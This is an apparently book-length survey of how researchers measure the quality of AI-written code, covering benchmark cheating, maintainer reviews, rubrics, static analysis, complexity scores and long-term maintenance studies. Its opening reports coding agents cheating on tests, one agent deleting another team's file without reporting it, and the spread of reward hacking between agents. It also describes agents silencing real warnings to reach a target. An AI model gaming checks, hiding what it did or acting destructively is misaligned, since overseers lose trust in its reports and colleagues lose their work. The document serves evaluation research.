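Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the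 order among the models with the lowest rates means little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is much too wide to be chance.

Gray Swan counts cheating on many kinds of ordinary tasks, so these rates don't measure how much passing code is fake. In one task, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Still, a researcher who compares two agents by test scores alone takes a considerable risk if one of them cheats in half its runs.

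How an experiment is set up also affects cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's submission. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Studies with a model-only condition should therefore start each attempt without any record of earlier ones, because one agent's trick could otherwise raise the others' scores.

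Cheating by agents is hard to find afterwards because people and language models both miss some of it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that a program can tell when an agent takes one. This method is reliable for the planted shortcuts but less informative about others. To find those, a model can read the full record of each run and people can confirm what it flags, as NIST, the US standards institute, did in its analysis of agent runs. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses a similar monitor and treats its counts as minimums.

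### Asking maintainers, without telling them who wrote the code

Maintainers, who look after a project and decide what goes into it, can judge things that tests leave out. In a study by METR (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. For each one, they said whether they would merge it or ask for revisions, and why.

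METR didn't tell reviewers which changes came from AI. It removed leftover debugging files and mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. This kind of blinding is never perfect. The human changes were in the projects' public history, and experienced reviewers may recognise patterns common in AI-written code. Researchers can check how well the blinding worked by asking reviewers to guess whether a person or AI wrote each change.

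The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes. Some of the rejections probably came from disagreement between maintainers, and some may have come from standards that changed after the original merge. To correct for this, METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. After the correction, the AI's merge rate was still 24 percentage points below its test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. They often rejected changes for poor code quality, but some changes broke other code or didn't fix the issue.

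The correction is rougher than it looks. The share of changes that reviewers accept is

accepted = m × s + (1 − m) × f

where m is the share that really is mergeable, s the chance that reviewers accept a mergeable change and f the chance that they accept one that isn't. Dividing by 0.68 treats s as 0.68 and f as zero. If reviewers accept 34% of a model's changes, m comes out at 50%. If they also let through one bad change in ten, m is 41%. And because s rests on 47 changes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put m anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's own error bars leave this uncertainty out.

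The METR study is a poor guide to what agents can do now, but its limitations don't make test scores a reliable guide to what maintainers would merge. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR says that better prompting would probably fix many of the problems. However, it also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI.

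For most changes, only one maintainer gave a verdict, so the study can't show how often two would agree. Measuring agreement requires at least two reviewers for a sample of the changes. Suppose both accept 40 out of 100 changes, both reject 30, and they split on the other 30, with each accepting 15 that the other rejects. They agree 70% of the time, but two people who each accept 55% of changes at random would agree 50.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

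κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so a single verdict from either of these reviewers is weak evidence about a change. Averages over many changes are more dependable, as long as the reviewers' errors don't favour one condition.

### Rubrics and FrontierCode

Reviewers agree more when they work from a rubric, a written list of what to check. FrontierCode turns maintainers' judgement into rubrics that researchers can apply to any number of solutions. To build it, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write tasks from their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers marked some rubric items as blockers, whose failure would stop them from merging a solution. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Other solutions receive a weighted share of the points,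 including points for style and readability.

One task asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same today, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainer still required a fix before merging, because if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place.

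Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also gives more weight to thoroughness, such as finding the same bug in a related part of the code without being told to look there. Scores fell for every model Cognition compared, including its own SWE-2.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
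| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These scores are not merge rates, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points. The share of solutions that clear every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score. The scores also don't show how far models are from people, because Cognition publishes no score for developers working under the same conditions.

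Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders cannot check them. Some rubric items rely on a language model's assessment of the code. A rubric can also be too narrow, as tests can, if it enforces one maintainer's taste. A study of the three conditions could score every solution with a rubric and have two blind reviewers judge a sample, to check whether the rubric scores match their judgments.

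### When tests and reviewers rank the conditions differently

Suppose the shop collects 100 solutions from an agent working alone and 100 from developers working with the agent, each for a different bug. It runs hidden tests on all of them, and blind reviewers decide which they would merge. Every solution they would merge passes the tests.

| | Pass the tests | Mergeable | Pass but not mergeable |
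|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Developers with the agent | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The agent scores ten higher than the developers on tests and ten lower on mergeability. This could happen if developers spend their time cleaning up the agent's work, so they fix fewer bugs but leave less for a reviewer to object to.

With 100 solutions per condition, neither lead is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval is about ±14 points for the agent's lead on tests and ±13 points for the developers' lead on mergeability. The difference in the last column is more certain, at 20 points (interval 9 to 31). So the shop has good evidence that tests overstate the quality of the agent's work more than the developers', but only weak evidence about which condition is better.

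The developers' lead is also reliable only if the blinding worked. If 40 of the agent's solutions were mergeable, but reviewers recognised its style and rejected a quarter of them out of distrust, the table would look the same. Reviewers who were equally strict with everyone would lower both numbers in proportion and leave the order unchanged.

The choice of measure also affects how much code colleagues must review. If they read every solution that passes the tests, they read two of the agent's solutions for each one they merge (60 read, 30 merged), compared with 1.25 of the developers' (50 read, 40 merged).

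## Measuring code quality with static analysis

A person needs time to judge a change the way a maintainer would, so few studies include such judgments for more than a few hundred changes. Static analysis, the automatic inspection of source code without running it, takes seconds per file. Researchers can therefore apply it to every monthly version of thousands of projects.

Static analysis tools check code against a list of rules and issue a warning wherever it breaks one. SonarQube, which several large studies use, has rules for likely bugs, such as a line the program can never reach, and for security weaknesses, such as a password written into the code. Other rules flag functions that are too long or nest conditions too deeply. SonarQube also measures duplication by finding repeated blocks of code, usually of ten or more statements. Some researchers add specialised tools. *Do These Violent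 Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which follows agent-written code after merging, uses Semgrep for security weaknesses and OSV-Scanner for outside packages with known vulnerabilities.

None of these rules would catch the shop's discount bug. Subtracting 10% from a total is ordinary code, and a tool that only reads the code can't determine that the subtraction should happen once per order. Static analysis can therefore supplement tests but can't replace them.

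### Counting the paths through a function

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. Here is a short Python function that the shop might use:

```
def price(total, member, code):
    if member:
        total = total * 0.9
    if code == "SPRING" and total > 50:
        total = total - 5
    return total
```

A function without decisions has one path, so the count starts at 1. Each `if` adds one. The `and` adds another, because the program checks the total only when the code is right. The complexity is 4. Drawing the function as a chart gives the same answer through the general formula

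complexity = arrows − boxes + 2

The chart has six boxes (three checks, two price changes and the return) and eight arrows between them, so its cyclomatic complexity is 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. A tester needs at most four tests to take every branch.

SonarQube also calculates cognitive complexity, which adds extra points for decisions inside other decisions. Three `if` statements in a row score 3, while three nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4.

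Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity can move in opposite directions. *An Exploratory Case Study of LLM-Assisted Refactoring and Gameplay Feature Generation* (2026) describes an AI system refactoring a file in a game, which means restructuring the code without intending to change what it does. Cyclomatic complexity rose from 65 to 76, while cognitive complexity fell from 118 to 96. Moving nested code into new functions would have this effect, because every new function starts its own cyclomatic count at 1. A researcher who reported only one measure could present the same edit as an improvement or as damage.

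### CodeHealth and other composite scores

Composite scores combine many such signals. The company CodeScene calculates CodeHealth, which rates each file from 1 (worst) to 10 by the number and severity of its code smells. These are patterns that suggest poor structure, such as a function with many paths or too many inputs. CodeScene looks for 25 smells in Python, according to *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026). Files that score 9 or more count as healthy, and those below 4 are in the worst category. The cut-off for healthy code was 8 in *Code Red* (2022), so the shares of healthy files in older and newer studies aren't comparable.

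CodeHealth is proprietary, so researchers who use it depend on CodeScene's choice of code smells and weights. CodeScene also employs Markus Borg, the lead author of *Echoes of AI*, which uses the score in its hand-over experiment. His team preregistered the experiment, which leaves less room for favourable choices in the analysis. But much of the evidence that CodeHealth predicts useful outcomes comes from CodeScene's staff.

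Two scores can also rank the same code differently. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared code by 20 models with human solutions to the same problems. Fifteen models did better than the humans on Pylint, which mostly checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 did worse on the maintainability index, which depends partly on cyclomatic complexity. The comparison counts wins and losses, so it doesn't measure how much more complex the models' code was.

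### Warnings per line, per task or in total

Suppose the shop's codebase grows from 10,000 to 20,000 lines after its developers start using an agent, and the number of warnings rises from 40 to 60. The total has risen 50%, but the density has fallen 25%, from 4 to 3 warnings per thousand lines.

The total number of warnings is the right figure for the person who has to deal with them, because 60 take longer to check than 40. Density is better for comparing codebases of different sizes or checking whether a typical line has become cleaner.

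Neither figure shows whether the new code is better than the old. If all 40 old warnings are still there, the 10,000 new lines contain 20 warnings, or 2 per thousand, half the old rate. But if the developers cleared 30 old warnings in the same months, the new lines contain 50, or 5 per thousand, which is higher than the old rate. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look only at new or changed code and compare it with its state before the change. Otherwise, when an agent edits one line of a file, they would wrongly attribute all the file's existing warnings to the agent.

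An experiment that uses the same tasks in every condition should report warnings per completed task as well as per line of code. If a developer fixes a bug in 50 lines with one warning and an agent fixes it in 200 lines with two, the agent's code has half as many warnings per line but twice as many for the same fix.

Studies compare code before and after a change in several ways. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran SonarQube on projects just before and after 1,210 agent-written pull requests were merged and divided the number of issues by the number of changed lines. Scanning the whole project catches problems outside the edited lines, such as a variable declared further up that the change leaves unused. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) scored only the added lines of 8,933 pull requests, which is simpler but does not count old problems that a change removes. Matching old warnings with new ones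 by line number is unreliable because one extra line at the top of a file shifts everything below it, so *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) matches them by rule and surrounding code.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found reports of both improvements and risks, but the studies' methods varied too much to compare easily. Following many projects over time with the same measures partly avoids this problem.

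He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. The comparison group was 1,380 projects without such a file that used the same main programming language and had a similar history of activity. They used a difference-in-differences analysis on monthly data up to August 2025.

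Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month after adoption, but the increase disappeared after two months. Warnings and cognitive complexity stayed high, averaging 30% and 42% above the levels estimated from the comparison projects. Duplication did not change significantly. In a rough breakdown without comparison projects, the largest increases were in warnings about naming, leftover code, complexity and style. Security warnings were rarer, but new ones rose from 1.8 to 3.8 per project per month.

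The 30% is a rise in the total number of warnings. In a second model that held growth in the codebase constant, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. He and colleagues conclude that most of the extra warnings came with the extra code. That may be right, but their first model also adjusted for lines of code, so the two results are somewhat hard to reconcile.

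The quality findings also depend on the statistical method. With an alternative estimator, which analyses each month's adopters separately, warnings were 10% lower after adoption and complexity was 4% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. He and colleagues suspect that this estimator lacks power because many of the monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects. But its 95% interval for warnings ends at about +14%, well below 30%, so low power can't be the whole explanation. The estimators also adjust differently for changes in the projects over time. The surge in output appears with every method, so it is the safer finding.

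Messier code probably didn't cause the surge to fade. By He et al.'s estimates, complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's boost to output. They think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing the Cursor settings, although those may have been busier months anyway.

### Agents that submit whole changes

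*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used the same measures and main method on projects with at least ten pull requests from coding agents such as Codex and Devin. In 401 projects, the agent was the first visible AI tool. Another 167 had already used an AI IDE (a code editor with built-in development tools), such as Cursor or an editor with Copilot. Most projects adopted agents between April and June 2025.

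| Average change after adoption | Cursor (He and colleagues) | Agent as first AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agent after an AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +4% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | +1% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +17% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +35% |

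Agents increased output only in projects where they were the first AI tool, but complexity rose by the same amount in those projects and in projects that already used AI editors. The estimated effects on warnings are also almost identical, but the estimate for projects with AI editors is not statistically significant because that group is smaller.

The last column is the weakest evidence. Complexity in those projects was already higher than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused the whole gap. There were also only 92 comparison projects, against 606 for the other group. The projects that already had AI editors were more popular, averaging about 7,500 GitHub stars (bookmarks) against 1,500, and changes may take longer to get through review in popular projects.

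The table doesn't show that agents produce fewer warnings than editor assistants, because the projects and months differ, and Cursor added an agent in November 2024, so many of its users had one. Neither study isolates the collaborative or model-only condition, because people decided what to merge and some of the comparison projects probably used AI tools that left no trace.

### What the scores predict

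A rise in complexity matters if complex code has more defects or takes longer to change. *Code Red*, by Borg and his CodeScene colleague Adam Tornhill, found that files with low CodeHealth in 39 company codebases had more defects and took considerably longer to develop. *Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024) found that the benefits of a higher score continue near the top of the scale. It measured time from when someone marked an issue as "In progress", combined with commit records, so the figures can include waiting time. Both studies are observational, and a file can be both messy and slow to change because its job is hard.

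In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review and fix 465 agent-written pull requests. Each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model, but the association disappeared once they accounted for file size. The median file had 2,146 lines in the worst CodeHealth category and 128 in the healthy one. They argue that poor code increases token use by making files longer. The data fit the simpler explanation that long files take more tokens to read equally well, in which case line count would predict token use as well as CodeHealth does.

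CodeHealth only weakly predicts whether AI refactoring will break code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* tested this on 5,000 Python programs from coding competitions. Five mid-sized models broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code, and the best of them broke 19% of healthy programs and 28% of unhealthy ones. The rates were 13% and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4% and 5% for Claude Code. Neither difference was significant, but these two tests used only 1,000 programs. Even for the mid-sized models, a prediction from CodeHealth, file length and the model's own uncertainty scored about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a prediction may help a team decide which files to check first, but it is little help in judging any single file.

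### False alarms

Some warnings are false positives, and their share can differ between conditions. Suppose SonarQube raises 60 warnings on the developers' code and 90 on the agent's. Reviewers who don't know who wrote the code check a random sample of each set and find that 50% of the developers' warnings are real problems but only 30% of the agent's, because one rule wrongly flags a pattern that the agent uses throughout its code. That leaves about 30 real problems in the developers' code and 27 in the agent's, although the agent's code had 50% more warnings.

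People and agents can also hide warnings. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an AI system that decides whether each SonarQube warning is real, then repairs the code or suppresses the warning. One way to suppress it is to add the comment `//NOSONAR`, which silences every warning on that line. This is sensible for a false alarm, but an agent told to reach zero warnings could also suppress a warning about a real fault. Researchers should therefore count the suppressions in each condition along with the warnings.

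### When the agent can see the score

Agents that don't see the CodeHealth score barely change it. In Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' study, the median change was exactly zero for all three models after the fixing agents acted on the review comments.

Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, tested the effect of giving a coding agent access to CodeScene's static analysis tool. The agent, running the fairly small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refactored 24,620 competition programs twice, once without the tool and once with unlimited use of it. The agent could not see the tests that the researchers used for grading.

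Without the tool, 41% of the agent's Java edits renamed variables and 6% moved part of a function into a new one. With the tool, the figures were 16% and 45%. A separate program that doesn't use CodeHealth classified these edits, so the increase in restructuring isn't an artifact of CodeHealth's scoring. CodeHealth scores rose in 47% of Java files without the tool and 82% with it.

There were also side effects. The share of Java files that passed their tests fell from 77% to 69%, with smaller falls in C++ and Python. Splitting a long function means its pieces have to pass data to one another, and warnings about functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825 in Java. The average CodeHealth score still rose. On files that started in bad shape, the agent was more likely to produce a working improvement without the tool than with it.

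This experiment can't show how much of the gain is better code, because the same score guided the agent and graded its work. The agent with the tool also took about twice as many turns and used three to five times as many tokens, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra attempts. *REFINE* (2026) had agents remove code smells with three model configurations and also checked other measures. Smells declined in every configuration, but maintainability and testability did not improve consistently. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), the older GPT-4o similarly fixed most style problems but only slightly improved what the code did.

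Developers usually have static analysis tools in their editors, so the agent should have them too. Researchers should then grade the code by other measures.

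## Measuring the cost of later maintenance

Warnings and complexity scores only predict how hard the next change will be. Researchers can test that prediction by asking someone to change the code and measuring what happens. The difficulty of later changes matters because maintenance made up about 70% of the total cost of software in an analysis by Barry Boehm, cited in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026).

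### The total cost of a change

The full cost of a piece of code is

total cost = writing + review + repair + (later change 1 + later change 2 + … + later change n)

where repair means correcting defects in the original code, and each later change counts the work of modifying that code for some new purpose. Suppose a developer at the shop saves an hour by writing the discount fix with AI, but the code is a little harder to follow, so each later change to it takes 40 minutes instead of 30.

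| Minutes of work | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 120 | 60 |
| Review | 20 | 20 |
| Repair | 10 | 10 |
| Six later changes | 6 × 30 = 180 | 6 × 40 = 240 |
| Total | 330 | 330 |

If AI cuts the time to fix a shop's checkout page from two hours to one, but each later change takes 10 minutes longer, the extra time cancels the hour saved after six changes. A study that stopped timing when the developer submitted her fix would report that AI halved the work. If the shop replaced the page after two changes, AI would have saved 40 minutes overall, and after ten changes it would have added 40 minutes.

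The comparison therefore depends on how much longer each later change takes and how many changes there will be. Experiments can estimate the extra time per change. Nobody knows the number of changes in advance, though the histories of existing projects give some idea.

### The hand-over experiment in "Echoes of AI"

In a hand-over experiment, one group of developers writes code with or without AI, and new developers then extend it without knowing which code was written with AI. At the shop, half of the first group might fix the discount bug with AI and half without. The second group would then add gift cards to the fixed code, and any difference in how long they took between the two versions would estimate the effect of AI use on the time needed for one later change.

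Borg and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of this kind. Of the 449 people who signed up, 151 completed a task, and 95% of those were professional developers. They worked on RecipeFinder, a small Java web application. In the first phase, 39 developers with AI and 37 without it added recipe search by time, and the median time taken was 30.7% shorter with AI. In the second phase, 75 other developers, all working without AI, each added search by cost to a randomly assigned solution from the first phase.

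| Second-phase result | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending code written without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values for all four differences are well above that.

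The experiment by Borg and colleagues can't rule out that AI-assisted code takes longer to change later. The 95% interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. If the first task takes three hours by hand, a 30.7% saving is 55 minutes, and two later changes that each took 38 minutes longer would use it up. This is a pessimistic reading, because the estimate itself is that later changes are faster with AI-assisted code. The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75, the chance was 57%.

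### The causal diagram and the Bayesian analysis

Random assignment in the second phase made the maintainers of the two kinds of code comparable, but it did not do the same for the developers who wrote the code in the first phase. Borg and colleagues let those developers work largely as they preferred, so that nobody would be tempted to break the rules. Developers who habitually used AI and liked it went into the AI group. The group without AI had fewer Java beginners and more advanced Java developers, so the AI could have looked worse than it was because its users were less skilled.

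To decide what to adjust for, the team drew a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One path is the effect they wanted to measure:

AI use → first version of the code → second developer's time

Another path connects the same two ends through the first developer:

AI use ← preference for AI ← first developer → Java skill → first version of the code → second developer's time

The second path would produce a link between AI use and time even if AI had no effect. The team blocked it by comparing authors with equal Java skill, and also adjusted for how habitually the author used AI and whether the second developer finished in one sitting. Such adjustments only work for causes that are in the diagram and measured well. Authors rated their own Java skill on a three-level scale, and the diagram has no separate variable for causes such as an author's carelessness.

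Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a statement of which effects are plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it. Borg and colleagues used a neutral, an optimistic and a pessimistic prior for each outcome. For time, the optimistic prior came from the 55% gain in Peng and colleagues' Copilot trial. With the neutral prior, code that a habitual AI user had written with AI took the next developer 12.6% less time on average. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true effect with 95% probability if the model and prior are right, runs from 46% less time to 33% more.

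The probability that such code saved any time was 76% with the neutral prior and 38–39% with the pessimistic one. Because the choice of prior can reverse the conclusion, the data are weak evidence of the effect's direction. The estimated gain in CodeHealth was 0.10 points (0.02 to 0.19) and changed little between priors. The gain from having a developer with advanced rather than beginner's Java skill write the code was larger, at 0.16 points.

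### What one hand-over leaves out

The participants used AI tools from late 2024, and the maintainers in the second phase worked without AI, which is now unusual. Borg and colleagues call for a repeat of the study in which the maintainers also use AI.

They also tested only one later change to a small program, and extra cost may take longer to appear. Among developers who extended AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of those who extended code written without AI assistance. The next developer to change the program would have had to work with those functions.

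The amount of code added is a related concern. In the first phase, the median AI user added fewer lines than the median developer without AI (123 against 166), but four AI users added more than 2,000 each, one of them more than 10,000. Nobody without AI added more than 660. The two largest contributions also had the highest CodeHealth scores in the phase, so a score averaged over files can fail to reflect the burden of having more code to read.

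Many of the completion times are rough estimates. Of the 151 participants, 73 said they hadn't finished in one sitting, which made their recorded times useless. The team emailed them to ask for estimates to the nearest half hour, used the 67 it received, and discarded 11 completion times longer than 16 hours. The resulting errors probably affect both groups alike, but they widen the intervals.

Borg and colleagues assigned 225 people to the second phase and analysed only the 75 who submitted a working solution. If some of the code was so confusing that people gave up on it, the results leave out the effort spent on it. Twenty-four of the first-phase solutions had no completed extension, but their CodeHealth was about the same as that of the others (8.32 against 8.35), which is mildly reassuring.

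A stronger study would also randomise the first phase, recruiting only people willing to work under either condition, and would have several maintainers work on each program in turn. This is expensive, so most evidence about longer periods comes from public projects.

### Flaws that stay in the code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom*, by Yue Liu and colleagues, analysed 302,600 commits from 6,299 public projects whose commit records attribute them to Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. The team ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether each new issue remained in the project's latest version. Of the 464,900 issues the team could track, 22.7% remained.

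| Age of the issue | Share still in the code |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The share doesn't fall with age, as it would if developers removed flaws at a steady rate. They may be removing most flaws early and leaving the rest alone, but the age groups also come from different projects and tool versions. In one case, Devin passed an undefined variable to a function in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. In another, Devin added a web request with no time limit in December 2024, and it was still there when the team checked in 2026.

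AI commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. But they added about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed.

This study can't show whether 22.7% is high, because it has no baseline of human-written code. The team thought such a baseline would be unreliable, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Flaws in human-written code might last just as long. The method also counts a flaw as resolved when someone deletes or rewrites the whole file, which lowers the rate.

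The average also hides a lot of variation between commits. Only 9% of the commits introduced any issues, and those that did introduced about 17 each. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, and the error rates they reported imply that 48 were still in the code, about twice the overall rate of 22.7%. A small number of commits probably introduced huge batches of issues that someone later deleted together. If so, 22.7% is a poor guide to a typical commit.

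### Survival, churn and rework

Other studies track lines of code rather than the flaws in them. They use three main measures, but the same name can mean different things in different studies.

| Measure | What researchers usually count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code survival | How long a merged line stays unmodified | Lines that last because nobody uses them, or because people are afraid to touch them |
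| Churn | How much recently merged code people change or delete within a set period | The reason for the change, since fixing a bug and adding a planned feature look the same |
| Rework | Commits added to a pull request after its submission | Everything after the merge, and faults that the reviewer didn't notice |

Say the developer's discount fix has 100 lines, and she adds two commits after a colleague's comments. Over the next 90 days, someone changes 15 of the lines to support gift cards. Rework is two commits, churn is 15% and survival at 90 days is 85%. None of these measures shows whether adding gift card support took ten minutes longer than it should have, which the cost formula requires.

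Results conflict on whether human-written code lasts longer than agent-written code. According to Rahman and colleagues, one research group found that human-written lines survive longer than those of every agent it studied. Another group, which followed 182 projects, found no significant difference in how soon people changed the two kinds of code, but found that corrective changes were 49% more frequent in agent code.

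Rahman and colleagues checked whether the cause was the way survival is measured. They ran 88 versions of the survival analysis on 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects, varying choices such as whether to track a line by its number or its content, and whether renaming a variable counts as a change. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and almost no combination of choices reversed that.

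For Devin, which works more autonomously, the result depended on the statistical method. When the analyses treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, only 3 did, no more than when the team shuffled the labels at random.

Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each change. *Will It Survive?* (2026) weights every pull request equally, so that one very large contribution can't determine the result. In Rahman and colleagues' earlier work, agent-written lines lasted longer than human-written lines in the same project when each pull request counted equally, but not when each line did.

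Researchers often identify bug fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "fix". Rahman and colleagues compared this method with labels that people had assigned by hand. Keyword rules agreed poorly with the hand labels (a kappa of 0.38), while language models agreed with them about as well as a second person did (0.69 to 0.72). When the team applied the design of the 182-project study to its own data, the finding about corrective changes depended on which classifier it used, which makes the 49% figure uncertain.

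### Who carries the burden

In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made most of the changes to agent-written code, however the team counted. Total hours don't show who did that work. A developer may save an hour and never see the code again, while a senior colleague makes all the later changes.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied this shift in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. GitHub's June 2021 preview of Copilot officially supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C++. The team used difference-in-differences to compare projects in supported and unsupported languages over the year before and the year after the release.

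Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines and 4.3% more pull requests than expected. Rework rose 2.4% with the number of pull requests held constant. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits. The most active quarter, whom the team calls core contributors, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. That is about 164 fewer commits and 10 more reviews a year for the average core contributor.

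Xu and colleagues conclude that maintenance crowded out the core contributors' own work. That is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because each extra review would have had to displace 16 commits. Core contributors' pull requests also changed by about as much as other people's, so some core contributors may just have been making fewer, larger commits. The team couldn't see who had used Copilot, so the estimates rest on the assumption that nothing else favoured the five languages.

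The direction of the effect is still plausible, and the evidence predates tools that can write a whole pull request. In a more recent case that Xu and colleagues mention, the open-source project cURL stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after AI-generated reports of security flaws overwhelmed its reviewers.

### When agents do the maintenance

In the example, a person spent an extra hour on the six later changes. If an agent makes them instead, an extra ten minutes of its time on each may cost very little, provided it gets the change right and nobody has to spend longer checking it.

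*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared clean and messy versions of the same code, using six matched pairs and 33 tasks. The agent finished its tasks equally often on both but left a smaller footprint on the clean code. Clean code therefore seems to help agents as it helps people, though a study this small could easily have missed an effect on success.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested how the code's author affects later bug fixing. They took 1,377 problems from four benchmarks and removed the bodies of the functions involved in each. An agent rewrote the functions, and the team kept the versions that restored the old behaviour and still had the original bug. An agent then tried to fix each bug twice, once in the human-written code and once in the agent-written version.

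Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases, and the human-written code led to the better result in 64% of them. Each attempt ran only once, but chance alone would split such cases about evenly. Complexity and other standard metrics mostly did not explain the gap. It was most clearly associated with differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors.

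The human-written code also had two advantages that original code usually has in benchmarks built from public projects, because the tests fit it best and the models may have seen it in training. A cleaner test would use unpublished tasks with two newly written versions of the starting code. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were from 2025 or early 2026.

### Agents extending their own code

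A single follow-up task can't show problems that build up over successive changes. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) designed *SlopCodeBench* to reveal them, with 36 problems split into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new requirement and the code it wrote earlier, but no memory of writing it. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then more complex patterns, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that built Python into every part of the first version has to rewrite much of it.

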